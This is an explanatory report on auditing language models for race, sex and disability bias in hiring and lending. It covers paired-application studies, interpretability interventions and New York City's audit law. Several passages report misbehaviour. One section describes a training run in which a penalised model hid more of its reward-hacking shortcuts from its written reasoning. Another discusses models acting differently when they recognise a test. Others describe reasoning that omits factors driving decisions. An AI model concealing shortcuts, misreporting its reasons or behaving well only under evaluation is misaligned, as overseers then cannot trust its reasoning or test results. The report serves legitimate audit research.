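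| Spanish speakers | 1 model, 4.0 points | none |
| Writers of better English | none | 3 models, 2.1 to 4.8 points |
| Writers with a formal tone | none | 2 models, 3.3 to 4.4 points |

The race and sex effects are in the same directions as in most audits of recent models. But the hiring test used only one software job, so it can't show whether women would have the same advantage in other fields, such as nursing or construction.

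### Two loan decisions, worked through

Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In explaining both decisions, it discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, but it called the ratio an insurmountable concern in the rejection and said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it in the approval. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 93 extra approvals. It cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision differed between the two versions.

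Many of the other 87.6% of flips may have been random rather than caused by religion. The researchers ran the models at a temperature of 0.7 and took one answer per version, so some decisions would have flipped even between two identical files. The reported p-value (the probability of a result this lopsided by chance) implies roughly 350 flipped pairs, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. If the 130 were random, about 130 of the 220 probably were too, which leaves around 90 flips for religion to explain. The model cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped pairs, or about 43, so it might have disclosed nearly half of the flips that religion caused.

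By the same arithmetic, the model's result on ethnicity looks much worse. In one pair of applications, a 55-year-old janitor reported an income of $156,564. The model rejected the version that described him as Caucasian, on the grounds that the income was implausible for a janitor and might indicate fraud. It approved the version that described him as African American, on the grounds that the same income was strong. Over 1,490 applications, the minority version gained 6.0 percentage points, or about 89 approvals, from roughly 150 flips. The reasoning cited ethnicity in 1.7% of those flips, or two or three pairs. Random flips can't explain why it left ethnicity out so often.

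A loan officer who saw only one file would find either explanation of the janitor's income reasonable, and doubting the figure is even good practice. Someone has to compare the two versions to see the fault.

### How much do omissions prove?

*Biases in the Blind Spot* also contains a good deal of evidence in the models' favour. The table below covers six of the seven models and counts each factor once for every model the researchers tested it on.

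| Outcome | Hiring | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning cited the factor | 354 (66%) | 773 (85%) |
| No significant effect | 165 (31%) | 122 (13%) |
| Unverbalized bias | 21 (4%) | 17 (2%) |
| Total | 540 | 912 |

Some of the 21 and 17 are also variants of one bias, such as two ways of signalling that an applicant is a woman.

The models' reasoning usually mentioned the factors with the largest effects. Moving a candidate's address to the employer's city raised the interview rate by 20 percentage points in one test, and the reasoning cited location in every pair where the decision changed. Better English raised it by 21.5 points in another, and the model cited this 79% of the time. Biases that the reasoning didn't mention averaged 3.4 points across all the tasks, which also included university admissions. An auditor who reads the reasoning will therefore learn about many of the big influences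 on a decision, but could miss a three-point preference by race, which may be illegal even though a larger preference for local candidates usually isn't.

A model can leave a factor out of its reasoning without trying to hide it. A few paragraphs can't list every small influence, and some omitted factors might be legitimate. Fluent Spanish, for example, could be useful at a company with customers around the world, even if the job advertisement doesn't ask for it. The researchers use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, fair or unfair, and they don't claim that the models conceal anything on purpose. They argue that reading the reasoning won't reveal these factors, whatever the cause of the omission.

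Citing a factor also doesn't make a decision fair. One race-related factor appeared in 67.5% of ordinary answers from xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. For instance, Grok described an applicant called Shanice as probably from an underrepresented minority. Its loan decisions tended to mention an applicant's background and then dismiss it as irrelevant to underwriting. The method counts a dismissal as a citation, so the factor drops off the list of unverbalized biases even if it still affects who gets the loan. A model that often mentions race and sex may therefore have a short list even if both affect its decisions.

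Training a model to reason at length did not make its stated reasoning more complete in the one comparison the researchers ran. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct share the same base model, but only QwQ had reasoning training. On loans, each had three unverbalized biases. Of the factors with a significant effect, QwQ cited 97.0% often enough to pass the threshold, and Qwen2.5 cited 97.2% often enough. Earlier research had found reasoning models far more likely to acknowledge artificial hints, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. Such a hint is obvious in the prompt, so it may be easier to report than a slight preference for formal prose.

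### What if developers penalise the reasoning?

A developer might want to train a model not to write remarks like the one that Shanice probably belongs to a minority. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, describes a training run that shows the risk of doing this. The run was small and separate from any production model. It penalized shortcuts, which are ways to earn a high score without doing the task properly, and the penalty also applied to the written reasoning.

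*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage reporting that words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without a penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

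If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen the mentioned shortcuts fall from about 89 to about 80 and thought the model was improving.

The run did not involve job or loan applicants, and a penalty on mentions of race might work differently. But a vendor could report in good faith that its new screening model mentions applicants' race far less often than the old one. An auditor would still have to run both models on the same matched applications to find out whether the decisions about whom to interview had changed or only the explanations.

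## Does a fair result in a test hold in real use?

An audit result applies to the prompt the auditor used, and an employer's prompt may be quite different. It may include the company's name, a description of its culture and a strict limit on how many candidates can advance. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added such details to a simple hiring test. Models that had treated Black and White applicants almost equally then advanced Black applicants up to 12 percentage points more often than White applicants.

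### Adding a company's name and culture

The researchers used between 110 and 120 real résumés from information technology. They gave each one names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White man or woman, and each model answered yes or no on whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. Another explicitly forbade both favouring and penalising historically disadvantaged groups. A third told the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions, and the longest was a three-paragraph statement on equal opportunity.

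The simple prompt imitated those in earlier audits. The realistic prompt added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The table shows the results for Meta, averaged over the four instructions and calculated from the published acceptance rates. Negative gaps favour Black names.

| Model | White minus Black, simple prompt | White minus Black, Meta prompt | Accepted, simple prompt | Accepted, Meta prompt |
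|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −1.1 | −8.9 | 84% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.5 | −8.4 | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | −1.1 | −6.6 | 75% | 59% |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.5 | −2.1 | 95% | 80% |
| Gemma-3 12B | +0.7 | −10.3 | 86% | 53% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −0.5 | −3.8 | 93% | 83% |
| Mistral Small 24B | −1.9 | −11.6 | 87% | 40% |

Under the Meta prompt, all seven models also favoured women on average, by 0.3 to 6.8 points, though GPT-4o had already favoured them by nearly 4 points under the simple prompt. The direction was the same when the researchers replaced Meta with General Motors or Palantir.

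Meta's careers page praises diversity, which might have led the models to favour Black and female applicants. Karvonen and Marks deleted the section on diversity and reran the test on the three commercial models. The gaps stayed about the same size.

The acceptance rates suggest another explanation for at least the size of the gaps. A model that accepts 95% of applicants makes few borderline decisions that a name could change. With the company details added, every model accepted fewer applicants, and the two that still accepted the most, Gemma-2 27B and Gemma-3 27B, had the smallest gaps. The models may have had the same bias in the simple test but made too few borderline decisions for it to show. The gaps would still matter in real hiring, because employers usually have to reject most applicants.

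These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The five newer models that Vohra and Ravikiran audited in September 2026 shortlisted only 56% of hiring applications, so a gap could easily have appeared, and none did. But nobody seems to have published results from the company-description test on models of that generation.

### Inferring race from a college

To test without names, Karvonen and Marks anonymised the résumés and added one line saying the candidate was an active member of a college's alumni network for people in technology. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are not Black. They chose colleges of broadly similar standing in the same two cities.

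All four open models the researchers tested preferred the applicants from Howard and Morehouse, by about 2 to 8 points on average. The models' decisions therefore still depended on race, or on something the models associate with those colleges. The researchers acknowledge that the colleges may also differ in prestige and academic focus. Their best evidence that race is responsible is that a correction to the models' internal states, which they built from other texts that signalled race, also removed most of the college gap.

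### Reasoning first, and a stricter cut-off

Karvonen and Marks also had commercial models write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering. With the Meta description still in the prompt, the racial gap fell to about 2 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to almost nothing for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o still favoured Black applicants by about 4 points, although the researchers describe the bias as eliminated.

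The gap returned when the researchers added that the job had more than 200 applicants and that only those in roughly the top 10% should get an interview. It rose to about 8 points for Claude, 7 for Gemini and 5 for GPT-4o. On average, all three models exceeded the limit: Claude accepted 62% of applicants, Gemini 47% and GPT-4o 20%.

Under one of the instructions, GPT-4o accepted 6.3% of White applicants and 12.6% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.5 for White applicants.

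A keyword search and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or sex in the written reasons. The researchers then tested Claude Sonnet 4 with its trained reasoning switched on, in a setting where it favoured Black and female applicants by 10 to 11 points. The decision on 63 résumés changed with the name and pronouns, but the reasoning never mentioned race or sex. In one pair, the model accepted Tamika Williams because skills from a military career would transfer to a technology company. It rejected Todd Baker, whose résumé was otherwise identical, partly because his experience was mostly military. This is a clear case of unverbalized bias, though the test covered only one occupation and a few models.

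### Correcting the model's internal states

Since instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks tried to stop the models from using race and sex at all. Like Cook and Kazinnik, they first found a direction in the model's internal states that represents race, using short invented scenarios, and another that represents sex. For each new application, they then moved the model's state to the midpoint between the two groups' averages along each direction:

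$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Here $v$ is the internal state, a long list of numbers, and $u$ is the direction for race, scaled to length 1. The product $v \cdot u$ measures how far the state lies along that direction, and $b$ is the midpoint between its averages for White and Black applicants. If those averages are 4 and 2, $b$ is 3. If Greg's résumé produces 4.2 and Jamal's 1.9, the correction sets both to 3 and leaves the rest of each state unchanged. Adding a fixed amount, as Cook and Kazinnik did in their lending test, would shift both values equally and leave them 2.3 apart.

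With the Meta prompt, the correction brought the average racial gap below 1 point in all four open models. But it also lowered Gemma-3 12B's score on a general knowledge test by 3.7 points, and the other three models' scores by about 1 point or less. Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 53% to 67%, while Mistral's fell, so an employer would have to check again whether the corrected model selects suitable people. Most customers of commercial models can't use this method.

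### Why did an instruction work for loans?

Bowen and colleagues eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap with one sentence telling it to use no bias, but Karvonen and Marks still found gaps in hiring when they used longer and more forceful instructions.

Bowen and colleagues compared the same loan prompt with and without the instruction, while Karvonen and Marks put an instruction in every prompt and varied the surrounding text, so their results can't show how large the gaps would have been without one. The loan prompt with the instruction resembles their simple prompt, where the gaps were also small. Nobody knows whether the instruction about bias would still have worked if the loan prompt had included several paragraphs about a bank's values and its tolerance for risk.

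The race signal also differed. The loan prompt stated race outright, while the hiring test implied it through a name or a college, and an applicant's college is a normal thing to consider.

The direction of the gaps may matter most. GPT-4 Turbo had disadvantaged Black borrowers, while the hiring models favoured Black applicants. If a model responds to "avoid bias" by helping disadvantaged groups rather than ignoring race, the instruction would close the lending gap but not the hiring gap. The evidence for this is thin. Of the four instructions, the one that ruled out favouring disadvantaged groups produced the smallest gap, about 6 points averaged over the seven models. But the long statement also warned against favouring any race, and it produced the largest gap, about 8 points. Running the hiring prompts without any instruction would test the explanation directly.

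An instruction to be fair can also work in one product and fail in another. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had coding agents grade answers that all came from one language model but were labelled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher scores to answers labelled with the names of more capable models. An instruction to rate fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex.

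### Can a model recognise a fairness test?

A model might also behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. According to *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, if a model acts on this recognition, its behaviour in the test may not predict its behaviour in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) identifies evaluation awareness as a limit on what its alignment tests show.

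No published study appears to have tested whether models decide more fairly when they detect a hiring or lending audit. Such detection could explain why the racial gaps in the hiring test grew once the prompts became more realistic, but so could the lower acceptance rates. Karvonen and Marks note that when a model detects that it is being evaluated, it is hard to tell from its behaviour alone whether it is really fair or only behaving fairly because of the evaluation.

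It is hard to measure whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that choices such as which question to ask the model and how to score its answer could affect the result more than the differences between models did. The paper also leaves open whether models act on this recognition when nobody asks them about it.

Paired audits can be easier to disguise than other tests. The AI Security Institute notes that some tests are hard to disguise because they involve high-stakes tasks that models don't yet do in practice. Employers already use models to screen résumés, so a realistic résumé in an employer's usual prompt gives the model little sign that it is being tested, and the model sees the matching résumé only in a separate session. Stock materials are riskier, because a model that has read about famous discrimination experiments could associate the names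 used in them, such as Lakisha and Jamal, with a test.

### What developers report

Direct questions about stereotypes are much easier to recognise, and at least one leading developer still relies on them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, measures demographic bias with the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. One question describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks who was forgetful. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A second version adds a sentence that identifies the forgetful person.

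Mythos 5.1 answered 100% of the ambiguous questions correctly and had a bias score of 0.03% (zero means no lean towards or away from stereotypes). On the questions with enough information to answer, it was right 89.9% of the time and had a bias score of −0.91%. It was slightly more likely to avoid a definite answer when the correct one would have confirmed a stereotype. The card's section on bias also covers political even-handedness and elections, but it has no results on résumé or credit decisions.

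These scores are weak evidence of how fair a model will be in hiring. In the study by Bai and colleagues, GPT-4 did almost as well on such ambiguous questions and still tended to recommend White candidates for executive jobs. Anthropic also ran the benchmark without a system prompt (an operator's standing instructions to a model), which an employer would normally supply. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) found that minor details such as the format of the answer choices could reverse the direction of bias scores and change the ranking of models.

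### Do human reviewers correct the model?

Employers often have a person make the final choice. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), an experiment led from the University of Washington, tested whether that person would counteract a biased recommendation.

The researchers recruited people online and analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 of them, covering 16 jobs. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four about equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified. Participants who didn't pick him had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other, which revealed a preference.

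Participants first chose without help and then with recommendations from a simulated AI. Its recommendations were balanced in some rounds, moderately favoured one group in others (at rates taken from real embedding models), and went entirely to one group in the rest. The table shows how often people picked more White candidates than other candidates.

| AI recommendations | Share favouring White candidates | People's choices, high-paid jobs | People's choices, low-paid jobs |
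|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately for White | about 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Entirely for White | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately against White | about 25% | 25% | 23% |
| Entirely against White | 0% | 9% | 14% |

When the AI was moderately biased, people's choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. They resisted only the most extreme recommendations, and only slightly. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Even people who called the recommendations poor followed them to some extent. For high-paid jobs, they were 44.6 percentage points less likely to prefer White candidates when the AI recommended none.

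Some participants took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before seeing any résumés. They chose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype up to 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

The design probably exaggerates how much people defer. The four candidates were equally good, so participants could follow the recommendation without hiring someone worse. They also had no stake in whom they hired. But real shortlists also contain near-ties, and a recruiter who handles one vacancy at a time may never see enough recommendations to notice a bias.

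*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters on a working recruitment platform who searched a database themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and that more deliberation led to fairer lists. This fits the first row of the table, where people choosing without recommendations showed no significant preference. Recruiters may be fair on their own but still pass on a model's bias when they start from its shortlist.

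### What a realistic test has to copy

An auditor should start with the employer's exact reasoning setting and prompt, including the company description, any anti-bias instruction and the required answer format. Karvonen and Marks's prompts did not meet this standard, since they mostly lacked detailed job descriptions.

The test should use application documents like those the employer receives, with colleges, clubs and employment gaps left in. Changing only the name tests just one clue to an applicant's demographic group. A second round can remove the names and vary a college or association, provided the alternatives are equally relevant to the job.

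The test's cut-off and applicant pool have to match those in real use because together they determine how many decisions are close. Suppose an applicant's name decides the outcome for one in five borderline applicants, always in the same direction, and for nobody else. If a tenth of the pool is borderline, the gap is 2 percentage points. If half of it is, the gap is 10 points, with no change in the model.

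The model version can matter as much as the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 62% of applicants when instructed to accept only the top 10%. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected almost everyone under the same instruction, so Karvonen and Marks had to relax the limit to measure anything. If a supplier replaces the model, the employer should repeat the audit before relying on the new one.

The human reviewer is the hardest part of real use to reproduce in a test. One recruiter can't judge both versions of a résumé without noticing the similarity, a problem economists also faced when they tested employers for bias. The auditor can give each recruiter one version at random, with the model's recommendation attached and the usual time limit, and compare the final choices across many recruiters. Adding a second group that sees no recommendations would show how much of any gap comes from the model.

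## Why can fair statements and unequal treatment exist in the same model?

Post-training teaches a model to state that race and sex should not affect hiring, but it can also make the model's hiring decisions depend more on both. Gaebler et al. and Gao et al. suspected that post-training had caused the gaps in their audits, but neither team tested this. Testing it requires comparing versions of the same model from before and after post-training. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compares ten such pairs.

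### Ten models before and after post-training

Wang and colleagues tested 29 models, 20 with post-training and nine without. They used US labour-market data on 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment, to invent candidates with plausible skills, education and experience. Each résumé had eight versions, one for each combination of sex, race (Black or White) and disability. A block near the top stated all three. A model read the résumés of two candidates for the same job and picked one. Each model made 70,800 of these choices.

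The two candidates always had different qualifications, so the researchers used a regression to separate the effect of each trait:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{pick } i)}{\Pr(\text{pick } j)} = \sum_{d} \beta_d\,\Delta d_{ij} + \sum_{q} \delta_q\,\Delta q_{ij} + \lambda\,\Delta p_{ij}$$

Here $\Delta d_{ij}$ is the difference between candidates $i$ and $j$ on a trait such as sex, $\Delta q_{ij}$ is their difference on a qualification, and $\Delta p_{ij}$ indicates which résumé came first. The weight $\beta_d$ measures how much a trait changes the choice when everything else is equal. Across the 20 post-trained models, the weight for women was 0.119. Since $e^{0.119} \approx 1.13$, the models picked a woman 13% more often than an equally qualified man, or about 53 times in 100. They picked Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones.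 All 20 models favoured women and 18 favoured Black candidates, but some favoured disabled candidates while others favoured non-disabled ones.

Human employers behaved differently in the earlier experiments that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, giving Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses, disabled applicants 41% fewer, and women 4% more.

Within the ten pairs, post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413% and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. These percentages are large partly because the effects started close to zero. The table converts the regression weights into how often a candidate would beat an equally qualified rival and how much education would have the same effect.

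| Candidate and rival | Wins before post-training | Wins after | Worth in education before | Worth in education after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman against man | 50.6% | 53.2% | +1.2 years | +1.3 years |
| Black against White | 50.5% | 52.4% | +0.9 years | +1.0 years |
| Disabled against non-disabled | 49.1% | 47.8% | −1.6 years | −0.9 years |

Before post-training, the models' choices depended little on anything in the résumés. Post-training raised the weight of every qualification as well, by between 235% and 352%. A model that picks almost at random discriminates little, but also fails to recognise good candidates. Compared with a year of education, being a woman or being Black mattered only slightly more after post-training, and being disabled mattered much less. (Compared with grades or technology skills, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew by 40% to 55%.) Much of the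 amplification therefore looks like a general increase in sensitivity to what a résumé contains, although the candidates who lose out still face a wider gap.

The models already leaned slightly towards Black candidates before post-training, so these pairs don't show post-training reversing a preference for White candidates. Gao and colleagues used such a reversal to explain the difference between GPT-3.5-turbo and later models.

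The study also has two limits. Wang and colleagues stated each candidate's race, sex and disability, and a label can have a much larger effect than a name, as it did in the mortgage audit by Bowen and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also didn't ask the models for their principles, so the study measures how post-training changed decisions but not whether the models' statements became fairer.

### Credentials and missing information

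An employer who believes a group faces more obstacles may infer more ability from a credential when a member of that group holds it. The post-trained models' choices fit this pattern. A one-standard-deviation increase in average skill level raised the log odds of selection by 0.19 for a White man without a disability. The effect was larger by 0.13 for a woman, 0.12 for a Black candidate, and 0.14 for a disabled candidate. Women and Black candidates also got more credit for each year of work experience, while disabled candidates got slightly less.

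Missing information had the opposite effect. Candidates with no work experience had no work section on their résumés, so the descriptions of skills in that section were missing too. The models marked down everyone who lacked this section, but they marked down women and disabled candidates more. Women's advantage over men fell from 0.136 log odds among experienced candidates to 0.096 among inexperienced ones. The disability penalty rose from 0.072 to 0.121, so the models picked disabled candidates about 11% less often than equivalent non-disabled candidates when both lacked experience, compared with 7% when both had it. The extra penalty for inexperienced Black candidates was too small to distinguish from zero across all 20 models, although post-training significantly increased it in the ten pairs.

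Wang and colleagues say these two mechanisms help explain why post-training helped women and Black candidates but not disabled ones. Their figures only partly support this, because the mechanisms can account for disabled candidates gaining less than women but not for their ending up worse off. For a candidate with average qualifications, the larger reward for credentials raised the log odds by 0.140 for a woman, 0.061 for a Black candidate and 0.037 for a disabled candidate. The penalty for missing information lowered them by between 0.011 and 0.015 for each group. Together, these effects should have raised disabled candidates' log odds by about 0.02, but post-training lowered them by 0.053. The regression attributes the loss to the disability label itself, though that estimate is imprecise.

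### What the training data contain

Most developers keep their post-training data private. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, is the only model in this study whose post-training data is public. Wang and colleagues used language models to classify the 110,295 safety examples in that data, about 5% of the total. Disability appeared in 4.6% of them, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%. The differences were larger among examples about how people perceive or treat a group, where disability appeared in 22% fewer examples than gender and 33% fewer than race. Among examples that argued for a group's equal standing, disability appeared in 34% fewer than gender and 40% fewer than race.

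The researchers then looked for a matching difference inside the larger Olmo 3 model. They changed one trait on one résumé and measured how far this moved the model's internal state towards picking that candidate, before and after post-training. A model updates its internal state in a series of layers. In the final layer, post-training had shifted the effect by +0.440 for being Black, +0.267 for being a woman and −0.083 for being disabled.

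This is suggestive, but three groups are very few for a correlation, and disability differs from race and sex in other ways that could matter. For example, an employer may have to make adjustments for a disabled worker, and a model trained on human text may associate disability with the cost of those adjustments. Retraining Olmo 3 with more examples about disability would test the researchers' explanation directly, but they did not do this.

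### When the prompt doesn't mention race

A question about principles names race, while a screening task usually doesn't. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Blind* that this difference can greatly affect how biased a model's answers are. They tested Llama 3 70B before and after post-training with two kinds of prompt. One asked whether the model agreed with a stereotype, such as a link between "black" and "revolver". The other only asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words like "revolver" and "wallet". Post-training cut biased answers to the direct question from 49.6% to 8.1%, but raised them from 64.1% to 91.4% on the pairing task, where an unbiased model would score about 50%.

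The researchers took a smaller Llama 3 model's internal state for "black" or "white" in the pairing task and inserted it into a question about whether a word referred to race or colour. Before post-training, the answer hardly favoured either meaning, but afterwards it favoured colour. The researchers infer that the model applies what it learned about fairness only when it represents the words as racial. Inserting a clearly racial representation of the two words into the pairing task reduced bias from 97.3% to 71.2%, and training the model to represent them as racial cut it to 42.4%.

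This explanation probably doesn't apply to Jamal's résumé. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake in the pairing task, the larger model gave biased answers only 38.5% of the time, so it did respond to an obvious racial signal. The explanation is more plausible for weaker clues, such as a hobby or a neighbourhood. It is also unclear how much of the effect is racial, since a model that reads "black" as a colour may be repeating the colour's old association with evil.

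Recognising race doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the résumés stated race outright, and most of the post-trained models still favoured Black candidates.

### Suppression and removal

Post-training could make a model's output fairer by removing an association, such as the one between nurses and women, or by suppressing it, so that the association stays in the model but doesn't affect the output. Suppression would explain how a model can pass a fairness test in one task and fail it in another.

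In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias* (2026), Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B continue sentences such as "My friend is an electrician". They scored each job from −1 (every continuation described a man) to 1 (every continuation described a woman). Additional training against gender bias moved the score for electricians from −0.90 to −0.17. However, the model's internal representations of the jobs still differed along the direction that separates female words from male ones. These differences had shrunk but were still larger than those along nearly all of 200 random directions.

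The researchers also tested whether the model used this information. Before the additional training, they removed the gender component from the internal state at every layer, with a correction like the one Karvonen and Marks applied to hiring models. Their measure of how strongly the model sorted jobs by gender fell from 0.44 to 0.08, so the model had been relying on the information. The additional training also failed to reduce the bias when the model wrote bedtime stories, as we would expect if the training suppressed the bias only for certain kinds of prompt.

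### Equal approvals, different internal states

Tripathy and Buckmann, two Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity, looked for suppression in lending. They gave Google's Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a typically Black or typically White name. The model approved 27.3% of the applications with White names and 27.1% of those with Black names. It made different decisions within 22 pairs, favouring the White name in 12 and the Black name in 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

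The researchers then compared the model's internal states. At each layer $l$, they averaged the difference between the internal states $h^l$ for the two versions of each application:

$$\mu^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\left(h^l_{i,\text{Black}} - h^l_{i,\text{White}}\right)$$

The length of $\mu^l$ grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. But it was only about 1% of the size of the whole state both midway through the model and near the end, so the difference between the groups seems to have grown at roughly the same rate as the whole state over the second half of the model.

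To see whether this difference could affect a decision, Tripathy and Buckmann added a multiple of it to the internal state of a single application:

$$\tilde{h}^l = h^l + d\,\alpha\,\mu^l$$

Setting $d$ to 1 pushes the state towards the Black average, and setting it to −1 pushes it towards the White average. The strength of the push, $\alpha$, ranges from 5 to 40. The test covered 100 pairs. Pushing the state towards the Black average at strength 40, in layers 18 to 24 of the model's 48, turned nearly all of the 32 approvals for applications with White names into denials. Pushing it towards the White average had little effect on approved applications with Black names, and neither push turned many denials into approvals.

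Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B also approved both groups at about the same rate, but the intervention mostly changed decisions on applications with Black names, the reverse of the Gemma result. This makes it harder to attribute the Gemma result to a stereotype that Black borrowers are riskier, because two models that had learned that stereotype should show the same asymmetry.

In Gemma's later layers, the intervention had little effect, even though the difference between the groups was largest there. Adding the difference from layer 46 at layer 24 reversed every approval at a strength ($\alpha$) of only 10. The researchers conclude that the later layers still carry information that could change a decision, but that the model has learned not to use it there. However, the difference from layer 46 is much longer than the one from layer 24, so the same $\alpha$ produces a much larger change.

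Tripathy and Buckmann also found that some prompts and further training could upset the balance and produce unequal approvals.

### Does this mean the model is biased in use?

The intervention shows that amplifying the difference between the groups can change Gemma's decisions, but not that the difference affects real applicants. At a strength of 1, the intervention moves an application with a White name about as far as changing the name to a Black one would on average. The paired audit changed the name this way 1,500 times and found no consistent effect on approvals. The pushes that reversed nearly all the approvals at layer 24 were 40 times as large, or roughly 40% of the size of the whole internal state, which is larger than any applicant's name would cause.

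Large pushes can also make a model work in ways it normally doesn't. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that common interventions often put a model into states that ordinary text doesn't produce. Some of these states are harmless, but others can activate pathways that the model doesn't otherwise use. In the mortgage study, the intervention disrupted the third model, Llama-3.1-8B. In the layers where it had an effect, "approve" and "deny" together received less than half of the model's probability, although the prompt allowed no other answer.

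It isn't clear how common the problem is. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) looked for it in grammar and pronoun tasks. In the older GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on activity outside the normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one grammar test, but that test deliberately excluded the model's usual pathway.

Tripathy and Buckmann reply with a placebo test, repeating the procedure with pairs in which both names were White or both were Black. The average difference was much smaller, and adding it reversed far fewer approvals. This is good evidence that the model distinguishes the two racial groups and doesn't just react to any change of name. It is weaker evidence that the racial direction has a special influence on decisions, because multiplying a smaller difference by the same $\alpha$ gives a smaller push. Tripathy and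 Buckmann don't report a test with a placebo as large as the racial difference. Even that test would show only what the model does under a push far outside its normal range.

Removing information is a better test of whether a model uses it. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, studied two small models that did treat names unequally in simulated hiring and university admissions. They found the part of each model's internal state that represented race and replaced its value for each applicant with the average across races. This cut Gemma 2B's bias by 37% to 57%, which is strong evidence that race had been affecting its decisions. But the correction could fail when the researchers changed the format of the prompt or stated the applicant's race, so an auditor can't assume that a model represents race the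 same way in every prompt.

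## What does New York City's bias-audit law require, and has it worked?

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). Employers must have an independent auditor test certain tools every year and publish the results. The law has produced more than a hundred public audits, but few employers seem to publish one, and those that do often reveal little about how a tool treats applicants.

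### Which tools count

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 applies to tools that screen job applicants or employees up for promotion, but not to lending. A covered tool uses AI or statistics to produce a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, that the employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, had to decide what "substantially assist" means. It settled on three cases, set out in *§ 5-300 Definitions* in the Rules of the City of New York:

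- The employer relies on the output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

Suppose one employer gives a language model's score 40% of the weight, and an interview and a work sample 30% each. The law requires an audit for that use. A second employer that uses the same model but weights the three equally needs no audit, as long as the score never overrules the other two. An applicant can't tell the two employers apart. The test also depends on employers knowing how much weight they give a recommendation. In the experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, people who made the final choice themselves still followed a moderately biased AI almost exactly. A recruiter in that position could sincerely describe the AI as one factor among several.

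A language model's yes-or-no verdicts, scores and rankings all count as simplified output under the law. It is less clear whether a prose summary of a résumé does. The rules exempt tools that only translate or transcribe text, and a summary does more than that, but it doesn't have to contain a score or a recommendation.

The law also covers only people who have applied for a specific position. According to the city's June 2023 guidance, an employer needs no audit to scan a bank of résumés or invite people to apply. A system such as LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant, which searches a database for candidates, can therefore leave someone out before the law applies. The job must also have a link to the city, such as an office there where the employee works at least part of the time.

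### What the auditor has to calculate

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. A vendor may arrange the audit, but the employer is responsible for making sure it happened.

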